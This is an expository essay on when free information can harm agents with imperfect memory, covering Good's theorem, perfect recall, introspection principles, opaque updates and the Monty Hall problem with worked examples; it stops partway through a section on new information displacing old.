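# When agents with imperfect memory should refuse free information

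## Free information, knowledge and memory: the terms and the standard theorem

The value of information is the payoff an agent can expect if it chooses after learning something, minus the payoff it can expect if it chooses without learning it. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known result about this quantity in 1967. He proved that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, which means that it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average payoff. His proof assumes that an agent keeps what it knew before when it learns something new. People, organisations and computer programs often lose earlier knowledge, and the theorem gives no guarantee when they do.

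Suppose someone has tossed a penny and a dime. An agent has seen that the penny landed heads but has not seen the dime. A bystander offers to show it the dime for free. The agent can remember only one coin, so if it looks at the dime, it will forget how the penny landed. Soon afterwards, it will have to place a bet. Whether it should look depends on what the bet is about, whether it will notice that it has forgotten something, and what it will do about the missing information. The same two coins can illustrate most of the terms needed to work this out.

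### States, knowledge and partitions

A *state* is a description of the world that specifies everything relevant to the decision. With two coins, there are four states, HH, HT, TH and TT, where the first letter gives the penny's result. An *event* is a set of states. For example, "the penny landed heads" is the event {HH, HT}, and "the coins match" is {HH, TT}.

The agent's *possibility set* P(w) contains the states it considers possible when the true state is w. If the coins landed HH and the agent has seen only the penny, then P(HH) = {HH, HT}.

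An agent *knows* an event when its possibility set lies inside that event. The knowledge operator K maps an event E to K(E), the set of states w at which P(w) is a subset of E. At HH, our agent's possibility set is {HH, HT}, so it knows that the penny landed heads, which is true in both states. It does not know that the coins match, although they do, because it still considers HT possible and they don't match there.

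Information is *partitional* when every possibility set contains the true state and any two possibility sets are either identical or have no state in common. Seeing the penny gives {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}, which divide the four states without overlap. An agent with partitional information never knows anything false. At any one moment it can also tell what it knows and what it does not, because it would have the same possibility set in every state it considers possible.

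Standard Bayesian models assume that an agent's possibility sets form a partition, but this assumption can fail. *Don't Look Now*, by the philosophers Ahmed and Salow, describes an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. From a glance, the agent can tell the direction only to within one step. If the hand points at 53, the agent's possibility set is {52, 53, 54}; if it points at 52, the set is {51, 52, 53}. These sets overlap without being equal, so they do not form a partition.

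A *refinement* only splits possibility sets, so it keeps every old distinction. An agent that sees the dime and still remembers the penny moves from {HH, HT} and {TH, TT} to four sets of one state each, which is a refinement. The agent that can remember only one coin moves to {HH, TH} and {HT, TT} instead. Its new information still forms a partition, but neither partition refines the other, because the agent forgot the penny when it learned the dime.

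### Decision trees and perfect recall

Possibility sets suit questions about belief, but for questions about plans, game theorists draw a tree, in the form the mathematician Harold Kuhn gave it in 1953. Some nodes are chance moves, such as a coin toss, and at others the agent acts. Each path through the tree ends in a payoff.

An *information set* is a group of decision nodes that the agent cannot tell apart. A buyer who cannot judge a used car stands at one of two nodes, "sound car" or "lemon", and both belong to one information set. A plan must assign the same action to every node in an information set, so the buyer must either buy at both nodes or decline at both. *What You Earn from What You Learn*, by the computer scientists Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), defines a refinement of a tree as a change that splits some information sets but leaves the tree, the payoffs, the available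 actions and the chances unchanged. A thorough inspection of the car would split the buyer's information set in two.

When the tree has a single agent, a refinement cannot lower the best payoff a plan can achieve, because the agent can still follow any old plan by taking the same action on both sides of a split. This no longer holds when there are other players, and Berker and colleagues note that better recall can then hurt.

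An agent has *perfect recall* if it remembers everything it knew and did earlier. In a tree, this means that any two nodes in the same information set follow the same sequence of the agent's information sets and actions. The forgetful coin-watcher violates this condition. After it looks at the dime and sees heads, the nodes that follow HH and TH lie in one information set, although it saw the penny land heads before one and tails before the other. With only two dates, perfect recall requires only that the later possibility set lie inside the earlier one. At HH the agent's set goes from {HH, HT} to {HH, TH}, so TH, which it had ruled out, is possible again.

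*Absentmindedness* is a more drastic failure, in which one path through the tree passes through the same information set twice. A driver is absentminded if he passes two identical exits and cannot tell at either one whether he has already passed the other. Kuhn excluded such trees by definition, and John Isbell allowed them in 1957. The coin-watcher forgets but is not absentminded, because it always knows which stage it has reached.

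An agent may lack information because it never observed it, as with an opponent's cards in poker, or because it observed it and forgot. Only the second is a failure of recall. To separate the two, *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) introduces the perfect-recall refinement, the coarsest splitting of the information sets that gives the player perfect recall. For the coin-watcher, this would restore its memory of the penny without revealing a dime it had never looked at. Perfect information would reveal both coins, so using it instead would overstate the value of memory alone.

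The line between imperfect information and imperfect recall is blurry. As the same paper cautions, adding dummy nodes can turn any game of imperfect information into a strategically equivalent game in which only recall is imperfect. If the poker player glimpses the opponent's cards when he has nothing to decide, then forgets them before he bets, his options are unchanged, but his ignorance now counts as forgetting. A description of a forgetful agent therefore has to include what it knew between its decisions as well as at them. Information sets, in the usual sense, cover only the nodes where the agent moves. To express knowledge at the other nodes, Battigalli and Bonanno treat nodes as states and look for a partition of all of them, though they do so for games with perfect recall.

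### Good's theorem

In a three-page note, Good answered a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. He argued that the extra evidence leads to better decisions, or at least no worse ones. L. J. Savage had already proved a version of this result in 1954, and Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched one in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

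The set-up is as follows. The agent assigns each state w a probability p(w), and each action a has a payoff u(a, w) in each state. The expected utility of an action, EU(a), is the sum of p(w) × u(a, w) over all states. Before acting, the agent can observe a signal e for free. The possible signals form a partition, and after seeing e the agent replaces p(w) with the conditional probability p(w | e). Write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of a by those revised probabilities. Then

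V(now) = max EU(a)

V(look) = Σ p(e) × max EU(a | e)

where each maximum runs over the available actions and the sum runs over the signals. Good's theorem is that V(look) is at least as great as V(now).

For the proof, let b be the action that looks best now. Each state falls under exactly one signal, so the agent can work out the expected utility of b signal by signal and then average:

V(now) = EU(b) = Σ p(e) × EU(b | e)

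Now take any one signal e. The best action after e does at least as well as b does after e, because b is one of the candidates:

max EU(a | e) ≥ EU(b | e)

Multiplying both sides by p(e) and adding over the signals gives V(look) ≥ V(now), with equality only if some single action is best after every signal that might occur. The philosopher Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, summarizes the argument by saying that an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. Ahmed and Salow give the example of a government that sets taxes for the fifty American states. If it can choose the best regime for each state separately, it will secure at least as much net income for its citizens as if it must apply one regime everywhere, since it could always choose the same regime for all fifty.

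A worked example shows the sizes involved. A buyer can take a used car or decline it. A sound car is worth $1,000 more to her than its price, a lemon $1,000 less, and declining brings nothing. She thinks the car is sound with probability 0.6. A mechanic will give a free opinion, and whichever kind of car it is he is right 80 per cent of the time. A fallible opinion still yields a partition, provided that the states describe both the car and what the mechanic says about it. The four states have these probabilities:

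| | Car is sound | Car is a lemon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic says "sound" | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Mechanic says "lemon" | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

If she chooses now, buying has an expected value of 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = $200, so she buys. If she listens first and the mechanic says "sound", the probability of a sound car rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86, and buying has an expected value of about $714. If the mechanic says "lemon", the probability falls to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.27, and she declines because buying would have an expected loss of about $455. Her expected payoff from listening is therefore 0.56 × 714, or $400, so the mechanic's opinion is worth 400 − 200 = $200 to her.

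Listening can leave her worse off, because there is a 0.12 probability that the mechanic will condemn a sound car and she will miss out on $1,000. The theorem is about her average result, calculated from the probabilities she holds before she listens. A less accurate mechanic's opinion would be worth less to her, but never less than zero. If he were right only 55 per cent of the time, she would buy the car whatever he said, so his opinion would be worth nothing.

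Skyrms shows the same thing with a graph of the best available action's payoff against the probability that the car is sound. The payoff is zero while the probability is at most 0.5 and she declines, and then it rises to $1,000. This curve is convex, so a chord between any two of its points never passes below it. Listening replaces the point at 0.6 with a gamble between 0.86 and 0.27 that still averages 0.6. The value of that gamble lies on the chord, at $400, while the curve at 0.6 is at $200.

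### The assumptions behind the proof

Good's proof is short because it leaves many of its assumptions unstated. The table lists each assumption, where the proof uses it, and how it relates to memory.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | Does it concern memory? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent updates by conditioning | Its beliefs after the signal are p(w) conditional on e | In part: forgetting is one way of failing to condition |
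| The evidence is partitional | Each state falls under exactly one signal | In part: unnoticed forgetting can make possibility sets overlap |
| The agent forgets nothing | The revised probabilities still reflect all it knew before | Yes |
| The later self has the same goals and acts on them | The same payoffs u stand in both maxima | Only if the agent can forget its goals |
| Looking does not change the world | Payoffs and probabilities of states are the same with or without the look | No |
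| The agent has one ordinary probability function | The average over signals returns the original p(w) | No |

Most of the well-known counterexamples fall under the last two rows. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. In Schwarz's version of a case by Bradley and Steele, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography until she learns from a plot summary who the villain is. Reading a spoiled novel seems to be a different action from reading a fresh one. If so, Good's proof doesn't cover the case, because it compares the same actions before and after the look.

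In another of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has guessed whether the agent will look out of a window. If she guessed that it would look, she put $1 in a black box. If she guessed that it would not, she put $2 in a white box. The agent gives each guess a probability of one half. If it does not look, it takes the white box and expects $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box, which is worth 50 cents by the probabilities it had before looking. The act of looking lowers the expected payoff, even though the weather outside is irrelevant to the bet. Schwarz uses the case against Skyrms, who had argued that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it would bring about.

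Skyrms accepts that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory, on which an agent favours the action that would be the best news. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The agent can also take $1,000 that lies in plain view. An evidential agent will refuse a free look into the opaque box because, whatever it saw, it would then take the $1,000 as well, and that is bad news about what the box contains. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several conditions of Good's theorem, including the independence of states from acts, consistency over time, and priors that are proper and countably additive.

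*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2008) discusses three further reasons an agent might pay to avoid free information. Each can apply to an agent with perfect memory.

An agent can have reason to refuse free information when its uncertainty takes the form of a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias have been tossed and covered. The agent may bet on the fair coin, winning $3 on heads and losing $2 on tails, for an expected gain of 50 cents. Someone offers to tell it whether the two coins match. If they match, the fair coin shows heads exactly when the biased one does, so the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true if they don't match. An agent that judges bets by the worst probability in its set would accept the bet now but decline it after either answer, so it has reason to pay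 up to 50 cents not to be told. This widening of a single probability into a range is called dilation. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that ignoring relevant information can be better in such situations.

Another reason is that the agent's prior may be only finitely additive, meaning that the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases need not add up to the probability of the whole. Suppose two whole numbers are picked "at random" from all of them, each number having probability zero. By symmetry, the agent may give even odds that the second number is larger than the first. But once it learns the first number, it becomes certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are smaller than any given first number. It would then pay $90 for a bet that returns $100 if the second number is larger, though it valued that bet at $50 before learning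 the first number. Good's proof fails at its first step because averaging over the signals no longer gives back the original probability.

The remaining reason is that other people react when they know someone is informed. An owner who does not know the quality of his car may sell to a buyer who does not know it either. If he learns that the buyer has had the car inspected, he will take her offer as a sign that the car is good and may refuse to sell, so even a free inspection can lose her the deal.

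The row for partitional evidence is harder to classify, because the overlap can come from the senses or from memory. In Ahmed and Salow's clock case it comes from the senses. The agent can buy either of two bets, one that the hand points at an odd number and one that it points at an even number. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1. Without looking, the agent gives each bet an even chance of winning and buys neither. If the hand points at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. It buys the losing bet wherever the hand points, so looking is certain to cost it 60 cents. Only a hand at 53 would leave exactly these three possibilities, but the agent cannot use this fact to work out the position, because it does not know that these are the possibilities it is left with. The loss does depend on the agent giving the three positions equal probability.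 If it gave the true position a probability of 0.8, it would buy the winning bet.

Memory can produce the same structure. Suppose an agent remembers seeing a penny land heads but forgets seeing it land tails, and draws no conclusion from having no memory. When the penny landed heads, the agent's possibility set is {heads}, and when it landed tails, the set is {heads, tails}. These sets overlap too. If the agent reasoned "had it been heads, I would remember", it would recover the partition and know that the penny had landed tails.

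Plain forgetting can defeat the proof even without overlap. Conditioning can never make an agent unsure of something it was certain of, because if p(E) = 1 then p(E | e) = 1 for every signal e of positive probability. An agent that loses a certainty has therefore not conditioned its earlier beliefs on the signal. Its new beliefs are ones it might have had if it had seen the signal but never learned the lost fact. The proof fails at the step that compares the best action after e with b. An agent with perfect recall can always ignore a signal and do b anyway, but a forgetful agent may have preferred b only because of the fact it has lost, in which case its later self will see no reason to choose b.

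Skyrms found a condition that covers these cases without any description of the evidence. It requires the agent to trust its later probabilities in advance. In his notation, with pr_f for the probabilities the agent will end up with,

(M) Pr(q | pr_f = p′) = p′(q)

This means that, supposing its later probabilities will be p′, the agent already gives q the same probability that p′ does. Its present probability for q therefore equals the average of the probabilities it might later give q, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This property kept the buyer's gamble centred on 0.6, and together with convexity it is enough for Good's theorem. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, had already extended the theorem to evidence that shifts probabilities without delivering a definite proposition, such as a glimpse of a coloured cloth in poor light.

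Ulysses is a case where (M) fails. He expects the sirens' song to persuade him that the rocks are safe, but even supposing that it will, he now thinks they are dangerous. So he arranges for his crew not to obey him. His reasoning beforehand is sound, and the fault lies in the change of belief he foresees.

The coin-watcher also fails the condition. The agent is now certain that the penny landed heads, and is also certain that after looking at the dime it will give that event a probability of one half. By (M), its present probability would have to be one half too. Good's guarantee therefore does not apply to this agent, although this alone does not show that looking would harm it. Whether it would depends on the bet and on whether the agent, after looking, still knows that it once knew how the penny landed.

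## Describing what an agent remembers of its past beliefs

If an agent watching coins has forgotten how the penny landed but remembers that it once knew, it can notice that it has forgotten and allow for that. A description of its memory therefore has to cover what it remembers about its own earlier beliefs as well as about the coins.

### Three principles for two dates

Let P0(w) be the set of states the agent considers possible at date 0 when the true state is w, and let P1(w) be the corresponding set at date 1, which is later. K0 and K1 are the corresponding knowledge operators. A state determines both how the coins landed and what the agent knew at date 0, so "at date 0 the agent did not know that the penny landed heads" is an event, which the agent may or may not know at date 1.

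Dates matter when describing what an agent remembers of its past beliefs. Someone who has not yet seen the penny knows that he does not know how it landed. Once he has seen it, he no longer knows this, because it is no longer true, even though he has forgotten nothing. The dated version, "at date 0 I did not know", remains true.

Three principles connect the two dates. Each must hold for every event p at every state w. In the table, the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

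| Principle | In symbols | Condition on the possibility sets |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of facts | K0 p → K1 p | P1(w) lies inside P0(w) |
| Historical positive introspection | K0 p → K1 K0 p | P0(v) lies inside P0(w) for every v in P1(w) |
| Historical negative introspection | ¬K0 p → K1 ¬K0 p | P0(w) lies inside P0(v) for every v in P1(w) |

An agent with memory of facts still knows whatever it knew before. If it has historical positive introspection, it now knows that it knew those things then. If it has historical negative introspection and did not know something then, it now knows that it did not know it.

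The conditions in the last column come from taking p to be P0(w), the strongest event the agent knew at w. If the agent still knows P0(w) at date 1, then P1(w) must lie inside P0(w). Conversely, if P1(w) lies inside P0(w), it also lies inside every larger event the agent knew, so the agent still knows everything it knew before. The positive principle works the same way. If the agent knows at date 1 that it knew P0(w), then it must have known P0(w) at every state v it now considers possible, so each P0(v) lies inside P0(w).

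For the negative principle, suppose that at date 1 the agent at w considers v possible. Then it must have known at w everything it would have known at v. Otherwise there would be an event that it did not know at w but that, for all it can now tell, it did know. At v it would have known P0(v), so it must also have known P0(v) at w, which means that P0(w) lies inside P0(v).

The coin-watcher violates all three conditions. When the coins land HH, it loses a fact. It also fails the negative principle, because at date 0 it did not know that the penny had landed tails, but at date 1 it considers TH possible, and at TH it would have known that the penny had landed tails. It had seen the penny at both HH and TH, so at date 1 it still knows that it once knew which way the penny landed, and that it has forgotten. To represent an agent that forgets without noticing, we would have to add states in which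 it never saw the penny, and let it consider some of those possible too.

P1 combines what the agent observed with what it retained. Generoso (2022) objects to the same mixture in game trees, where a player's information sets reflect both the rules of the game and the player's ability to retain information. He describes the flow of information under the rules separately from the player's memory, which he models with possibility sets. If the players have perfect memory, his construction produces information sets that satisfy perfect recall.

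### When remembering ignorance amounts to remembering facts

If the agent's earlier information was partitional, memory of facts and historical negative introspection are equivalent.

If the agent has memory of facts, any state v in P1(w) also belongs to P0(w). It belongs to P0(v) too, because partitional possibility sets contain the true state. P0(w) and P0(v) therefore share a state, and sets in a partition that share a state are identical. So P0(w) lies inside P0(v), as the negative principle requires.

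Now assume the negative principle, and again let v be any state in P1(w). Then P0(w) lies inside P0(v). Since w belongs to P0(w), it also belongs to P0(v), so again the two sets must be identical. Since v belongs to P0(v), it belongs to P0(w). This holds for every v in P1(w), so P1(w) lies inside P0(w), which means the agent has not forgotten any facts.

The proof requires no assumptions about P1, so the later information need not be partitional. The same reasoning shows that the positive principle is equivalent to the other two.

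If an agent with partitional information remembers everything it did not know, it can also recover what it did know, because such an agent always knows when it is ignorant of something. Suppose it knew that the penny had landed heads. Then "I don't know that it landed heads" was false, so the agent did not know that statement to be true, and it later remembers this. Its later self can reason that if it had not known that the penny landed heads, it would have known that it didn't know. Since it remembers having no such knowledge, it can conclude that it knew the penny had landed heads, and therefore that the penny did land heads.

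This reasoning fails if the earlier agent could be ignorant without knowing it. Consider a host whose dinner guest may cancel by telephone. In state a the guest has cancelled, and in state b he is coming. If the guest calls, the host knows that he has cancelled. If there is no call, the host draws no conclusion from the silence. The sets are

P0(a) = {a} and P0(b) = {a, b},

which overlap without being equal. In state b the host does not know that the guest has cancelled, and does not know that he does not know it.

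Suppose that by the evening the host has forgotten any cancellation, but that a guest who is coming has sent word that he is on his way. The later sets are P1(a) = {a, b} and P1(b) = {b}. Historical negative introspection holds, so the host has an accurate view of his past ignorance. In state a he considers both a and b possible, and P0(a) = {a} lies inside both P0(a) and P0(b). In state b he considers only b possible, and P0(b) lies inside itself. Yet in state a he knew earlier that the guest had cancelled and no longer does, because P1(a) does not lie inside P0(a).

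Suppose instead that nothing happens by the evening and he forgets nothing, so that P1 = P0. Now the negative principle fails. In state b he did not know that the guest had cancelled. In the evening he still considers state a possible, and in state a he would have known it. The condition requires P0(b) = {a, b} to be a subset of P0(a) = {a}, which it is not. So he cannot say "this afternoon I didn't know that the guest had cancelled", although it is true. To know this, he would need to notice that there had been no call.

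In both versions of the story, the positive principle and memory of facts both fail when the host forgets the cancellation, and both hold when he forgets nothing. The two agree whenever the earlier agent knew only truths and knew that it knew them. They differ for the unmarked clock that Ahmed and Salow describe. Suppose the hand was at 53 and the agent forgets nothing. The agent still considers 52 possible, and if the hand had been at 52, it could not have ruled out 51. So it does not know that it knew the hand was between 52 and 54, and the positive principle fails even though memory of facts holds.

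### Delayed introspection in Vilks's logic

Vilks (1999), in *A Logic for Changing Beliefs with Applications to Reasoning about Choice*, takes the same three principles as axioms. He calls them perfect memory, delayed positive introspection and delayed negative introspection, and states them for a whole sequence of dates:

K_t p → K_{t+1} p

K_t p → K_{t+1} K_t p

¬K_t p → K_{t+1} ¬K_t p

His models list the sentences that the agent believes at each date, rather than using possibility sets. These lists are closed under ordinary propositional logic, but the agent needs a moment to reflect on what it believes, so it forms beliefs about its own beliefs one date late.

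Vilks wanted the delay to solve a puzzle about choice. Suppose that someone can take a $10 note or a $5 note, but not both, and prefers the $10. She is rational in the mild sense that if she considers both actions possible, she takes the one she prefers. She knows all this about herself, and she does consider both actions possible. If she can introspect instantly, she knows that she considers both possible and concludes that she will take the $10. But then she no longer considers taking the $5 possible, which contradicts the assumption that she considers both actions possible. The description is therefore inconsistent in a logic with a single date and instant negative introspection. Vilks's logic avoids the contradiction because she considers both actions possible at date 0 and knows at date 1 that she will not take the $5. Delayed negative introspection also lets her know at date 1 that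 she had not ruled it out before.

Vilks proves that his axioms yield exactly the sentences that are true in all his models. He does not derive any of the memory axioms from another, and in his setting they are independent. For example, an agent's date-1 beliefs might consist of a complete and accurate diary of what it did and did not believe at date 0, together with whatever follows from the diary by propositional logic. This agent satisfies both kinds of delayed introspection, but it need not believe any of the facts it used to believe, because the logic does not let it infer "it was raining" from "I believed that it was raining". If possibility sets contain the true state, the agent can make that inference, because everything it knew earlier was true.

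Whether remembering facts is good for an agent also depends on this difference between knowledge and belief. An agent is better informed if it keeps everything it knew, but if it never drops a belief, it can't correct a mistake. In Vilks's models, beliefs only accumulate, and an agent even believes at each date that everything it believed at the previous date was true.

We can also infer what an agent remembers from its choices. Savage showed how to deduce an agent's probabilities from its preferences. Morris (1996), in *The logic of belief and belief change*, extended his approach to the logical properties of belief that underlie economists' models of information. On Savage's approach, an agent is certain of an event if it does not care what it would receive if the event did not occur. Before the coin-watcher looks at the dime, it will pay nothing for insurance against tails on the penny.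 Afterwards it might pay a good deal. An observer who sees that change, and knows that no one has given the agent any reason to doubt what it saw, can conclude that the agent has forgotten a fact. The observer could also offer the agent bets about its own past knowledge to find out what it remembers of that.

### Perfect recall in dynamic epistemic logic

The two-date principles leave out what happened between the dates. Dynamic epistemic logic puts it in by giving each event its own operator. If a is an event, such as a look at a coin or a move in a game, then [a]p means that p holds after every successful occurrence of a. van Benthem and Liu (2004), in *Diversity of Logical Agents in Games*, describe an agent with perfect recall by the formula

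K[a]p → [a]K p

An agent can know beforehand that *p* will hold after *a*, yet not know after *a* that *p* holds. For example, a man may know that he is boring after drinking, but not know it once he has been drinking.

The formula corresponds to the condition that any situation the agent considers possible after the event must have come about, through that event, from one it considered possible before. As van Benthem and Liu put it, new uncertainties are always grounded in earlier ones. The coin-watcher's new uncertainty about the penny is not grounded in any earlier uncertainty.

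Van Benthem and Liu also describe how such an agent updates. After each event, two situations are indistinguishable to it exactly when the earlier situations were indistinguishable and the events were too. This rule builds in perfect memory, since the agent never loses a distinction it once drew between two situations. The agent can always distinguish histories of different lengths, so it always knows how many events have taken place, unlike the absentminded driver at his second exit.

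At the opposite extreme, van Benthem and Liu's memory-free agent remembers only the last event it observed. After an event, it can know only what is true in every situation where that event has just occurred. The coin-watcher is close to this, because once it has seen heads on the dime, it knows only what is true whenever someone has just seen heads on the dime. Agents that remember the last k events, for some fixed k, fall between the two extremes.

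Perfect recall also matters for plans. Van Benthem and Liu prove that if an agent with perfect recall knows what a plan will achieve, then after carrying out part of the plan, it will know what the rest will achieve. The result covers plans that branch only on things the agent knows at the time, and it does not hold for every kind of agent.

A companion principle reverses the direction. The literature calls it No Miracles, and its formula is

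⟨a⟩K p → K[a]p

where ⟨a⟩ means that a can occur and that what follows is then true. If the event will in fact leave the agent knowing p, then the agent already knows that p will hold after the event. It can still learn things, but only things it could have predicted it would learn from an event of that kind.

Suppose that the event consists simply in learning that E is true. By perfect recall, every state the agent considers possible afterwards must be one it considered possible before and in which E is true. By No Miracles, the agent must still consider all of those states possible. Together the two principles give

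P1(w) = P0(w) ∩ E,

which is conditioning without the numbers. The agent crosses out the states in which E is false and changes nothing else. Certainties behave in the same way under Bayesian conditioning: the agent is certain of H after learning E exactly when it was already certain of H given E.

### Knowing how one came to know

In *Opaque Updates* (2020), Michael Cohen argues that perfect recall can fail even when an agent has forgotten nothing. In his example, Ann is visiting a foreign village and looks at a clock tower that shows 12:00. The clock is reliable, but Ann does not know this before or after she looks. Many philosophers hold that a reliable source can give a person knowledge even if she does not know it is reliable. If they are right, Ann now knows it is noon. Had the clock been unreliable, she would have learned nothing about the time.

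Ann's look at the clock violates No Miracles. She learns that it is noon, but she did not know beforehand that it would be noon if she looked at a clock showing 12:00. For all she knew, the clock was broken. Cohen calls this kind of event an opaque update because the agent cannot foresee how it will change her knowledge.

Looking at the clock also violates perfect recall. Before she looks, Ann knows that if this look gives her knowledge of the time, the clock is reliable. Afterwards she knows the time, but she cannot rule out that the clock is unreliable and she learned the time some other way. Cohen's admittedly outlandish example is a benevolent God who plants the correct time in her mind. So she no longer knows that, if she knows the time, the clock is reliable. She loses this knowledge because she cannot tell which event taught her the time, not because she has forgotten any fact.

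Cohen uses this to answer an old objection. Critics say that if a glance could give Ann knowledge of the time, she could go on to prove to herself that the clock is reliable, which is too easy. He lays out the argument in steps:

1. After looking, Ann knows that it is noon.
2. Before looking, she knows that if the look leaves her knowing the time, the clock is reliable.
3. By perfect recall, she still knows after looking that if she knows the time, the clock is reliable.
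4. Whoever knows something knows that she knows it, so after looking Ann knows that she knows the time.
5. Therefore, after looking, she knows that the clock is reliable.

The critics conclude that the first step is false, while Cohen rejects the third. In *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning* (2025), he traces one defect of bootstrapping reasoning to a misapplied principle of perfect recall.

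A critic can reply that the case begs the question by assuming that an unverified source can give knowledge. Those who deny this will say that Ann never learns the time, so the story neither threatens either principle nor supports the claim that perfect recall can fail without forgetting. Cohen must therefore either defend the assumption or find a different example.

Ann's memory also meets the conditions of the two-date model. Suppose the states specify how she gets her information, and that before looking she had not ruled out any of the strange alternatives. Then she considers a state possible afterwards only if she considered it possible before, so memory of facts holds. If her earlier information was partitional, both introspection principles hold too. The dynamic principle is therefore more demanding than the other three, because it requires the agent to recognise the event that has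 just occurred, which even an agent with a flawless memory can fail to do.

Van Benthem and Liu allow for this, pointing out that a player in a game may be unable to tell one of an opponent's moves from another and that perfect recall should not exclude this. In their more careful version, a situation that the agent considers possible afterwards must have come from one it considered possible before, but it may have come through a different event that the agent cannot tell from the actual one. Ann satisfies this version and the coin-watcher does not. This weaker version is the better test of whether an agent has forgotten something, because an agent can also fail the stronger one by not knowing where its information came from.

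Cohen's dissertation, *Dynamic Introspection* (2021), treats the two principles as answers to two questions an agent might ask about its own knowledge: "where am I going from here?" and "how did I get here?" He applies the same idea to inexact observations, such as a glance at a clock hand that leaves a margin of error. Many philosophers take such cases to show that people can know something without knowing that they know it. Cohen argues that the problem is instead that the observation itself is opaque to the agent.

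Cohen restates his view of perfect recall in *Imperfect-recall, evidential partition, and Monty Hall* (2026). He argues that, in the logic of learning, the principle concerns the ability to know how one came to know what one knows and is "not really about memory". He also considers it central to attempts to justify Bayesian conditioning. In a talk on the same theme, *Imperfect Recall and Monty Hall* (2025), he gave diachronic Dutch book arguments as an example. These try to show that an agent that plans to update in any way other than conditioning will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Cohen connects recall to conditioning through cases like the Monty Hall puzzle, which do not depend on any disputed theory of knowledge.

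### The Monty Hall case

A game show contestant must choose one of three doors. One hides a car and the others hide goats. She picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens an unpicked door that hides a goat, choosing at random if there are two. He opens door 3 and offers to let her switch to door 2.

It is tempting to use three states, one for each place the car might be, and to cross out the third. Doors 1 and 2 then have a probability of one half each, and there seems to be no reason to switch. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) explains that this conditions in the wrong space. A state has to include what the host does as well as where the car is:

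| Car is behind | Host opens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | 1/6 |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | 1/6 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 |

If the host opens door 3, the second and third rows remain, with a combined probability of one half. The car is then behind door 1 with probability (1/6)/(1/2), or 1/3, and behind door 2 with probability 2/3, so the contestant should switch.

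In the larger space her information is partitional, since the host's action divides the four states into two pairs. With only three states, she learns either {1, 2} or {1, 3}. These sets overlap at door 1, so if the car is there, the state doesn't determine which one she learns. The three-state calculation would be correct if she were equally likely to be told "not door 3" in every state where it is true, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. But the host is certain to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, and only half as likely to open it if the car is behind door 1.

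*Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* describes the error in terms closer to Cohen's. Someone who is told a proposition learns that it is true, and also that she was told it rather than another she might have been told. To use the second fact, the Monty Hall contestant has to know how she came to learn the first.

A variation shows how much this knowledge matters. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and waits outside the studio while a friend tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he watches the host open a door in the usual way and sends her a message that the car is not behind that door. If it lands tails, he asks the host whether the car is behind door 3 and sends her the answer. The contestant knows this procedure but does not see the toss. She receives the message "not door 3".

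If she knew the coin had landed heads, she would give door 1 a probability of 1/3, as before. If she knew it had landed tails, she would give it 1/2, because a truthful "no" to a direct question is equally likely whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2. Since she does not know which, she has to allow for both. The probability that the car is behind door 1 and she gets this message is 1/12 with heads plus 1/6 with tails, or 3/12. For door 2 it is 1/6 with heads plus 1/6 with tails, or 4/12. So door 1 has a probability of 3/7 and door 2 has 4/7.

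Perfect recall in Cohen's sense fails for the contestant, even though she has forgotten nothing and knows as much about what is behind door 3 as someone who saw it opened. If the friend did watch the host, the contestant knew in advance that a message sent in this way would come from the host's choice of door, but now that she has the message, she does not know that it did. She can still condition correctly, as long as she conditions on having received the message and not just on what she learns from it about the car.

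Forgetting can put an agent in the same position. Suppose that the contestant sees the host open door 3, writes "not door 3" on a card, and later remembers neither the host nor his rule. From the card, she knows that the car is not behind door 3. But if she treats this as her whole evidence, she will think that doors 1 and 2 are equally likely and see no reason to switch from door 1. If she keeps door 1, her chance of winning the car is one in three, instead of the two in three she would have by switching.

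## Testing whether free information can leave the agent worse off

The contestant who kept only a card reading "not door 3" did badly because she misread the card. But even an agent that makes no mistakes can lose by looking at free information, because what it learns replaces something it needed.

### When new information displaces old

Suppose an agent knows the value of a bit A, which was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone offers to show it another such bit, B, for free. The agent can remember only one bit, so if it looks at B, it will forget A. It will later have to state A's value, and will receive 1 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong.

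If the agent declines the offer, it names A correctly and receives 1. If it looks and the bits are independent, seeing B doesn't help it guess A, so it is right half the time and expects 0.5. The value of the information is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the agent would give up as much as 0.5 to avoid seeing B. If B matches A nine times in ten, the agent can guess that A equals B and expect 0.9. The loss shrinks to 0.1 because B is a good but imperfect substitute for A.

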